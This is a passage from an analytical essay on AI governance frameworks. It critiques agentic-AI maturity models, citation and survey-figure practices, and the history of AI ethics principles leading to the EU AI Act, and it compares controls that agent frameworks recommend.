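where $m_{\min}$ is the lowest of the four layer scores and $\bar{m}$ is their average. Suppose a company publishes convincing evidence of perfect controls in three layers and nothing about the fourth. Its lowest score is 0 and its average is 0.75, so its overall score is only 0.30. In the worked example in the paper, even 0.40 is still level 1.

A deployment was included if there was enough public information to score at least two of the four layers. A company with perfect marks on two layers and no information on the others would get 0.20. Companies rarely publish details of their internal controls, and a security team may have good reasons to keep them private. The result therefore shows that none of the 35 had published evidence of strong controls on all four layers.

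Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that they scored conservatively, but in their conclusion they describe the layer for interactions between agents as "ungoverned" in every deployment they could measure, even though they measured only what was public. A company could test how much this matters by scoring itself twice, first from its public documents and then from its internal ones.

### Which frameworks researchers cite

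Citations measure awareness among people who write papers. For AI governance in general, *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine earlier reviews and concluded that the most cited frameworks include the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This is believable, because the first is a law companies must obey and the second comes from a well-known standards body.

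The evidence for it is thin, though. The team, at the Brazilian technology company Zup Innovation, searched two digital libraries for reviews from 2020 to 2024. They found 55 articles, which one person screened down to nine, all from 2023 or 2024. The results section doesn't give the number of reviews that cite each framework. Its answer to the question about frameworks mentions NIST's and about ten others, including Singapore's AI Verify and a Microsoft template, but not the EU AI Act.

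Their finding on principles has a similar problem. In the abstract, transparency and accountability are the most common principles, but in the results section transparency and privacy come first, followed by fairness and then accountability. The researchers may still be right about the two leading frameworks, but their conclusion is better treated as an impression than as a count.

A company that wants to know which framework its competitors use wouldn't learn much even from a proper citation count, because researchers cite a document for many reasons, including to criticise it or to explain why they wrote another one. The nine reviews also came out before most of the agent frameworks, so they can't show which of those have caught on.

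### Three citations of one maturity model

*Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026) proposes a maturity model based on NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with five levels and 12 areas of governance. It addresses "agent sprawl", in which a company accumulates duplicate agents, agents without an owner, agents that staff run without approval, and agents whose permissions keep growing.

Acharya writes that the academic literature lacks an empirically validated model connecting governance to business outcomes, and offers 750 simulation runs as validation. The runs cover five imaginary business scenarios at each of the five levels. Compared with level 1, simulated organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents and completed 32.6% more tasks effectively. By comparison, the first study of the WHO surgical checklist found a 36% fall in complications, which may be an overestimate.

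The paper also reports very large effect sizes, with Cohen's d above 2.0 between all levels. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the typical variation within each group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

In a simulation, $s$ depends on how much randomness the author puts into the program. Suppose two levels differ by ten incidents a year. If simulated companies at the same level typically differ by five incidents, $d$ is 2.0. Real companies vary in size, staff and luck, and if they typically differed by 20 incidents, $d$ would be 0.5. A large $d$ in a simulation can therefore mean that the simulated companies were too similar.

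At least three later papers cite Acharya's model:

| Citing paper | How the authors describe Acharya's model | What they introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Solozobov, May 2026 | It measures an organisation's maturity, not the evidence about a single decision | A five-level maturity model |
| Telukunta and colleagues, August 2026 | Simulation evidence links higher levels to less sprawl and fewer incidents, but it measures processes | A five-level maturity model |
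| Naik and colleagues, October 2026 | It assesses organisations and is "validated by simulation only" | An eight-level maturity model |

All three papers that cite Acharya's model point out what it doesn't cover and then introduce a competing one. None of them applies Acharya's model to an organisation, so the three citations are not evidence that it is catching on.

The teams had sensible reasons for doing this. They were interested in different problems, and applying someone else's model would have required access to a company. They also didn't have time for a long trial, because the last of the three papers appeared only about seven months after Acharya submitted the model to arXiv. But if each new paper cites earlier models only to explain what those models lack, models and citations can both multiply without anyone learning whether any of the models works.

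The descriptions in the table are also fair. Telukunta and colleagues say that the link between higher levels and fewer incidents comes from simulation, and they present their use of public evidence as an improvement on simulation alone. The risk is that someone citing their paper will leave out the word "simulation" and so claim that better-governed companies have fewer incidents, which nobody has measured with this model.

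### Wrong initials and self-citation

Citation errors make it harder to check who has cited a framework. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) lists the sprawl model under "D. Acharya" and shortens its title. Acharya's first name is Vivek, but the arXiv identifier matches, so it is the same paper. The error may come from confusion with D. B. Acharya, first author of a 2025 survey of agentic AI that Raji and Bashir cite. Someone searching by author and title could miss the citation or count one model as two.

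Raw citation counts also include self-citations. Solozobov's reference list contains six of Solozobov's own works from 2026, while three papers in total cite Acharya. Solozobov's self-citations are reasonable, because the new model builds on a data format and a program that Solozobov had already published. But an author who posts several related preprints in a year can gain citations quickly even if nobody else uses the work.

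Solozobov acknowledges that this literature is weak, noting that most of the sources from 2026 are preprints. The paper names two peer-reviewed works as anchors, one of them Solozobov's own, but its reference list gives only arXiv details for both. They may have passed peer review elsewhere, but a reader relying on that would have to check.

### How survey figures lose their context

Acharya's abstract opens with evidence of a governance gap: "Industry surveys report that only 21% of enterprises have mature governance models". It doesn't name the surveys, but the number and subject match Deloitte's. Deloitte's figure came from leaders' opinions of their own companies, all of which already used AI every day. In the abstract, the "companies surveyed" have become "enterprises", and the leaders' opinions read like fact.

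Telukunta and colleagues write that only about one in five enterprises has a mature governance model for agents, and they cite Acharya. Acharya's paper is a simulation study that takes the figure from a Deloitte survey, and Deloitte doesn't publish the question it asked.

Acharya's abstract also repeats a projection that poor governance and weak risk controls will cause 40% of agentic AI projects to fail by 2027. This closely resembles a June 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40% of such projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. If Gartner is the source, the abstract changed cancellations to failures, dropped costs and business value as causes, and added poor governance. Telukunta and colleagues repeat the claim with "a substantial share" in place of the number.

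Vishnyakova keeps more of the context, naming Deloitte and giving the sample size and the number of countries. The paper says surveys "confirm that agent deployment is outpacing governance", then cites the share of companies planning to use agents within two years, rounded up to 75%, and the 34% that use AI to transform their business deeply. Neither figure measures governance, so they don't support the claim. The paper also proposes its own four-level maturity model.

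## How AI ethics principles multiplied and consolidated, and how agent frameworks compare

AI ethics principles multiplied faster than anyone tested them, as agent frameworks are doing now. Between about 2016 and 2021, governments, companies and campaign groups published well over a hundred lists of AI principles. Attention then settled on a few official texts, one of which led to a law. Enough time has passed since then to see whether testing of these documents has caught up.

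### Counting the ethics documents

In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center felt she was hearing about "a new set of AI principles every other day" (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Several teams began to collect and count them.

The best-known count, *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared only 36 prominent documents, but in more detail. A public inventory opened by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, held more than 160 guidelines by April 2020 (Haas and Gießler, 2020, *In the realm of paper tigers*). *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) analysed the largest of these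 collections, 200 documents from 37 countries.

The totals differ mainly because the teams had different rules for which documents to include. For *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) kept 112 of 224 candidate documents. They generally left out laws, industry standards and academic research, and also dropped older versions of the same text and documents on narrow subjects such as self-driving cars. Corrêa's team included documents on robotics and data science, and read documents in five languages.

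The counts aren't independent either. Corrêa and colleagues started from AlgorithmWatch's list of 167 documents and another list of 90, and Schiff and colleagues checked their list against the one by Jobin and colleagues. Two counts may therefore agree partly because they include the same documents.

Some totals also changed as people repeated them. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) gives a total of 167 guidelines on its front page but 173 on the page that explains the inventory. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counts at least 84 initiatives, while *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) cites the same paper for at least 63, presumably from an earlier version. Corrêa and colleagues write that Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) covered 21 documents, 77% of which mentioned privacy. That percentage is possible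 with 22 documents (17 of 22) but not with 21, and Tidjon and Khomh (2022) give the total as 22 in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*.

Publication peaked in 2018, when 61 of the 200 documents in Corrêa's collection appeared, and 129 appeared between 2017 and 2019. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that scandals may have contributed, including Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising, which made headlines in 2018. The peak is probably real, but the fall after 2019 is less certain because AlgorithmWatch last updated its list in April 2020, and Corrêa's team had to find most later documents through its other sources.

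### What the documents agreed on

Jobin and colleagues found "a global convergence" on five principles: transparency (in 73 of the 84 documents), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). This sounds as though most documents endorsed the same five values, but the counts don't show that. If every document had left out one of the five, the counts could still have added up to 4 × 84, or 336. They add up to less:

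$$73 + 68 + 60 + 60 + 47 = 308$$

The published totals would therefore be possible even if no document contained all five principles. Many probably did, but at most 47 could have.

The shares also depend on how researchers group the principles. Jobin and colleagues found privacy in 56% of their documents, while Fjeld and colleagues found it in 97% of theirs. Fjeld's team had picked prominent documents and sorted 47 principles into eight broad themes, which are easier to match than narrower principles.

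Both teams found that the same word could mean different things. Some calls for transparency were for companies to publish source code, while others were for them to disclose how they used data, their systems' limitations or how much they had invested. Support for transparency didn't necessarily include support for audits, which came mainly from data-protection offices and non-profits. Companies mostly proposed technical solutions.

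### How a few official texts took over

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published its AI principles in May 2019, and 42 countries adopted them at once. In June, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's, which extended their reach to countries outside the OECD, such as China and Russia. The OECD also influenced the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system in much the same words as the OECD does.

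UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, followed in November 2021 with a recommendation that its 193 member states adopted. The recommendation covers some matters the OECD left out. Raji and Bashir give the example of proportionality, the idea that AI use should go no further than its purpose requires.

The European Union went from principles to law in about five years. In 2018, the European Commission appointed a group of experts from companies, universities and civil society. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019) set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (people should be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions). The group turned these into seven requirements, including human oversight, and added a checklist for companies.

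More than 350 organisations tried the checklist in the second half of 2019 and sent comments. The Commission used this feedback in a February 2020 White Paper to argue that existing law in many sectors didn't specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. It proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Palladino, in *Filling the gap between principle and practice*, describes the approach as mandatory requirements for high-risk uses and voluntary schemes, such as labels, for the rest. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its Article 14 makes human oversight, which the experts had listed as an ethical requirement, a legal one.

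Citations in China also favour official texts. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* reports that 110 papers in a sample of Chinese research on AI ethics referred to guidelines. Forty cited the EU expert group and 43 cited the EU's data-protection law. Among domestic texts, the researchers cited the Chinese government's principles more than industry's. But 37 papers cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from a 1942 short story, so wide citation is not evidence that a rule works.

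### Whether evidence picked the winners

The OECD principles were only a few weeks old when the G20 took them up, so nobody could have measured their effect on an AI system, and the G20 almost certainly didn't choose them based on evidence of results. The principles had the backing of 42 governments and contained little that anyone would object to. Mittelstadt notes that a review had already found that many earlier documents converged on principles similar to those of medical ethics, and that the OECD and the EU experts then endorsed this finding.

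The EU's process involved more checking. Trying out a checklist can show whether companies understand the questions and have the information to answer them. Such feedback from users is much stronger evidence than an invented scenario. But the Commission didn't compare AI systems whose developers had used the checklist with systems whose developers hadn't.

*Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE, would have been a likely choice if companies had picked AI ethics guidelines for their usefulness to engineers. Mittelstadt names it as an exception to the general lack of technical detail in such guidelines. Yet Haas and Gießler report that Facebook, Google and Twitter didn't implement it, even though many of their engineers were IEEE members.

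Documents do differ according to who convenes the drafting, though. Schiff and colleagues found that those from public bodies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) addressed more topics than those from companies, involved more outsiders in the drafting and covered law and regulation more fully. A government that consults widely may well produce a better text, but this doesn't show whether the text changes what developers do.

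### Mittelstadt's objection

Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that agreement on principles was a poor reason to expect ethical AI. The principles resemble those of medical ethics, which have influenced how doctors work, but medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests, while developers in private companies answer to shareholders. Over its long history, the medical profession has revised its rules after terrible failures, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi experiments on prisoners. The profession also has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and precedents. It can punish members too, since a doctor who loses a licence can't practise, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually carry on working.

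The main argument is that people who agree on a vague principle can still disagree when developers have to build it into software. Suppose two banks promise that their lending software will be fair. One designs its software to approve equal shares of men and women, and the other designs its software to be equally accurate for both. These goals can conflict, and each bank can say it has kept its promise. Mittelstadt adds that supporting the broad principle doesn't mean supporting a specific rule, so each bank would still have to defend its choice.

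One objection is that hospitals and drug companies face commercial pressure too. Mittelstadt accepts this but replies that strict regulation limits how far they can act on it. He adds that the approach "could be deemed successful" if a unified regulatory framework with clear duties towards users emerged from AI ethics.

The AI Act meets that condition only in part. It puts legal duties on companies that build or use high-risk AI, and EU lawmakers refer to the expert group's guidelines in its preamble. But it works more like a product-safety law than like medical regulation. It doesn't require developers to put users' interests first or to be licensed, though Mittelstadt suggested licensing for developers of high-risk systems.

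### Ethics washing and the reply to it

Critics also accused companies of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to avoid regulation. Mittelstadt points out that a developer gives up nothing by signing a vague code, while improving its reputation and giving politicians a reason to delay new laws. Haas and Gießler asked whether guidelines that nobody can apply or enforce might be worse than none. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues that such commitments have, at worst, stalled the development of stronger rules.

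The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU expert group, made a similar complaint in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He wrote that the group had removed "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Despite the weaker guidelines, the AI Act later banned some kinds of social scoring, though it doesn't cover military systems.

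Schiff's comparison is also consistent with the charge, because company documents dealt less with law and concentrated on problems with apparent technical fixes, such as biased algorithms. This doesn't prove a motive, since a company writing for its own engineers has an innocent reason to discuss software rather than legislation.

Defenders of AI ethics principles say the principles gave people something to build on. AlgorithmWatch argues that a company's public commitment is "not meaningless", because employees, campaigners and academics can hold the company to it, but that a company with no means of enforcement has to prove it is serious. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* recommends that internal auditors check systems against a company's declared principles before release, since there was no universal standard. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published a similar defence of ethical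 reflection, which warned that codes do little to shape behaviour without regulation or enforcement.

The path from the EU guidelines to the AI Act best supports this reply. The experts' requirements supplied a structure, and the trial of their checklist helped the Commission identify gaps in the law. But the guidelines are only one of the 200 documents in Corrêa's collection. The United States produced 58 of the 200, more than any other country, and EU institutions produced only nine, yet the EU was first to pass a broad AI law. Publishing many principles evidently isn't enough to produce a law. Nobody can know whether the EU would have legislated sooner without the guidelines, so both accounts may be partly right.

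### Years to test, and few tests

If frameworks go untested only because they need more time, the ethics documents should have plenty of evaluations by now. All 200 in Corrêa's collection are more than three years old, and most date from 2019 or earlier, which is enough time to have completed several 18-month trials.

Nobody seems to have counted how many AI ethics documents have been evaluated, and the censuses of these documents weren't designed to show it. Corrêa's team recorded 13 features of each document, including its length and the likely gender of its authors, but not whether anyone had evaluated it. Schiff and colleagues considered recording whether an organisation proposed a way to monitor or evaluate its principles, but gave up partly because such plans were largely absent or hard to classify, which they call "arguably a finding in itself".

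Tidjon and Khomh looked for gaps between principles and practice. They collected 121 "implementations", including 28 pieces of software, 26 guidelines, 20 laws and regulations, 10 training courses and 6 checklists. These show that people acted on the principles, but a guideline that implements a principle is another document that would still have to be tested to find out whether it works.

The closest thing to an outcome test is the experiment in which software developers made much the same decisions with and without the ACM's code of ethics. But the experiment didn't test any of the AI documents listed by Jobin and colleagues, which include the ACM's statement on algorithmic transparency but not its code of ethics.

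Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of codes in other fields, which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations made it part of their culture and actively enforced it. Haas and Gießler found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten of more than 160 AI guidelines. If the meta-analysis's finding also applies to AI, most of these guidelines had little chance of working.

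Lack of time therefore can't explain most of the missing evidence for this wave. Vagueness is a better explanation, because a researcher can't measure whether a company "respects human dignity" without first deciding what that requires. Writers tried to fix this after 2019. Hagendorff's *AI virtues* (2020) describes a "practical turn" towards more detailed guidance, though he says the new frameworks still relied on lists of principles. Consolidation may also have reduced the demand for tests, because few people had a reason to pay for a test of a company's 2018 principles once governments had started writing laws.

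Agent frameworks may not develop as the AI ethics principles did. Within about a year of the first rush of frameworks, researchers had compared outcomes for several agent controls, such as approval prompts and rules in software. The ethics documents have nothing similar after seven or eight years. Their history does show, however, that evaluations don't automatically follow as documents get older.

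### Six differences between the waves

| | Ethics principles | Agent frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Output peaked in 2018, a year before the OECD's text | Singapore published an official text in January 2026, soon after the first rush of papers |
| Authorship | Companies and governments wrote 24% each of Corrêa's collection | Public bodies, security groups, vendors and many small teams, in unknown proportions |
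| Specificity | About 2% of Corrêa's collection offered practical tools | Many name controls, such as approval before a payment |
| Testability | People disagree about what counts as fair | An auditor can check whether an agent has its own login |
| Commercial use | Mainly reputation and consulting | Also certification, insurance and software |
| Route to law | EU guidelines led to the AI Act | Mostly through general AI laws and recognised frameworks such as NIST's |

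The authorship row is less reliable than it looks because Corrêa's team left out academic papers, whereas most lists of agent frameworks include many. Under Corrêa's rules, a maturity model that three researchers posted as a preprint wouldn't count. Much of the apparent difference between the waves could come from these different inclusion rules, and comparing their raw totals would be misleading.

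Commercial interest isn't new either. The list by Jobin and colleagues already includes responsible AI frameworks from the British arms of PwC and Accenture, and PwC also supplied a count of 59 ethics documents to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*. The bigger change is that a company that could publish a promise to be fair in 2018 can now buy a certificate for its agents, insurance against their mistakes and software to restrict them.

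Agent frameworks are more specific than lists of values, but often less specific than an engineer needs. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) reviews general standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, along with NIST's agent initiative. These help an organisation decide what to govern and monitor, but they don't specify where in the software to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe action or which records someone would need to reconstruct a disputed one. Quessadda-Vial similarly finds that governance frameworks agree on accountability, human oversight and traceability but leave the implementation open. This is partly deliberate, since a standard tied to one company's software would soon be out of date.

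Being able to test a control also doesn't settle what counts as passing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use the example of a model that reveals personal data, a risk they match to seven outside frameworks. In published tests, an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the tester only asked for them, 51% after the tester showed it one example of such a leak, and 84% after three examples. The same model could therefore pass or fail depending on how hard the auditor tried, even if all seven frameworks covered the risk. A principle such as privacy has this problem too, but a specific control at least makes the disagreement visible and measurable.

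The law is also less settled for agent frameworks than it was for the ethics documents after the AI Act. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) notes that the Act's rules on human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity apply to agents in high-risk areas. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Act requires traceability but has no implementing rules specific to agents. A company can therefore know that it must be able to trace what an agent did, but not what kind of record would satisfy a regulator.

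### What the July 2026 review covers

Raji and Bashir's July 2026 review doesn't compare agent frameworks, so it doesn't establish whether they recommend the same controls. The 21 peer-reviewed papers it covers are mostly about what agents are and who should answer for them. Raji and Bashir label 15 of the papers as at least partly conceptual or theoretical and only one as empirical, a study of practitioners' views on governing agents in business processes.

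Raji and Bashir sort the papers into two approaches. One treats an agent as a system that pursues goals by itself, and describes features such as adaptability, autonomy and the ability to learn. The other starts from the law of agency, under which people can be responsible for what others do on their behalf. Among the papers taking this second approach, one group of writers would give agents limited legal personhood so that the agents could make contracts, but another writer rejects this and would hold people strictly liable, with much of the burden on manufacturers. Raji and Bashir observe that the debate relies on common law and neglects other legal systems.

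They also discuss privacy and describe Singapore's framework, including its five types of risk, from mistaken actions to disruption of connected systems. These subjects are useful for a first review, but readers would have to look elsewhere to learn which controls a company should install and whether those controls work.

### Whether frameworks ask for the same controls

Nobody seems to have compared the controls in agent frameworks as systematically as Jobin and colleagues compared AI ethics principles. The available examples suggest considerable agreement on four controls: a separate identity for each agent, least privilege (giving the agent only the access it needs), a log of its actions, and human approval for important actions.

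*The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes a minimal set of 14 governance measures for small and medium-sized companies, including permissions, an audit trail, rules for human involvement and a kill switch. It also recommends against running an agent through a shared account or permanently under an employee's identity. If five agents and a bookkeeper share a login, nobody can tell from the log which of them paid an invoice. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited in the paper, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell human activity from that of AI agents.

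*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the same trend in software. Major cloud companies have separately added identity management for agents to their products. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user and instead show that they are acting for a particular person, within limits that person has set.

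The agreement weakens when it comes to what each control requires:

| Control | Examples of who recommends it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | IMDA, the Cloud Security Alliance, the OpenID Foundation | Whether to identify only the agent, or also its tools and code |
| Least privilege | IMDA, *The Integrator Advantage* | Who decides what access a task needs |
| Logging | IMDA, *The Integrator Advantage* | How much to record, and whether anyone could alter it |
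| Human approval | IMDA, AIUC-1, Microsoft | Which actions need it, and what the approver sees |

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* shows that "identity" can mean very different things. Two security companies propose digital certificates that can confirm which agent is connecting but aren't tied to the tools it uses. Another proposal extends the OpenID login standard. A third, called BAID, produces a cryptographic proof that the agent is running particular code. If an attacker secretly replaced that code, the proof should fail, but an ordinary certificate might still look valid. All of these systems could count as "agent identity", much as very different policies could count as "transparency" in 2019.

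The agreement is also less independent than the number of frameworks suggests. *The Integrator Advantage* draws on NIST, OWASP, OpenID and the Cloud Security Alliance, so its list partly repeats theirs. Many frameworks recommend human approval, but people missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Limits on access have better evidence behind them, even though the two controls get a similar number of recommendations.

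### Signs of consolidation

The strongest reason to expect agent frameworks to consolidate is that different companies' agents can't check each other's credentials unless they use the same format. Ethics principles don't have this constraint, because companies can publish different ones without causing each other trouble. *Trust Without Trusting* reports that Anthropic has called for shared infrastructure and prefers open standards to proprietary ones. NIST's agent initiative is also working on protocols. Large cloud companies could also make one format the standard by building it into widely used products.

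Official texts have also appeared early. Both crosswalks and laws such as the Texas act already favour established frameworks like NIST's. The OECD, whose definition of AI has shaped legislation, has started to clarify what "agentic AI" means.

The number of rival proposals is still growing, however. *Anumati* (2026) describes eight related specifications and frameworks, including the Open Agent Governance Specification, OpenMandate, Policy Cards and a framework for financial services, and adds its own. Several of these do different jobs. One proposal, for example, limits what an agent does on its owner's systems, while *Anumati* covers how agents from different organisations agree on terms before they interact. A company could use more than one, but it would still have to work out which ones fit together.

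No governance document for agents yet has the standing that the OECD principles had by mid-2019. Singapore's framework is official, but it comes from one government, and American agencies have published several separate documents. Raji and Bashir want the OECD to write a framework for agents, as it did for AI in general, and they see a role for the United Nations. They also warn against repeating the early days of AI governance, when richer countries dominated the discussion. Jobin and colleagues found no AI ethics document that an African or South American country had issued on its own.

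Consolidation will probably be uneven. Identity formats and protocols have to work together, so a few will likely replace the rest. But a consultancy loses nothing if the five levels in its maturity model differ from a competitor's, so maturity models and readiness assessments could keep multiplying for years after the technical standards have settled.

Official texts written later can draw on more evidence. An 18-month trial of Singapore's framework that began when version 1.0 came out in January 2026 could report in mid-2027. If an international body adopts rules for agents before then, it will have to choose them without results from a trial of that length, much as the G20 did in 2019.
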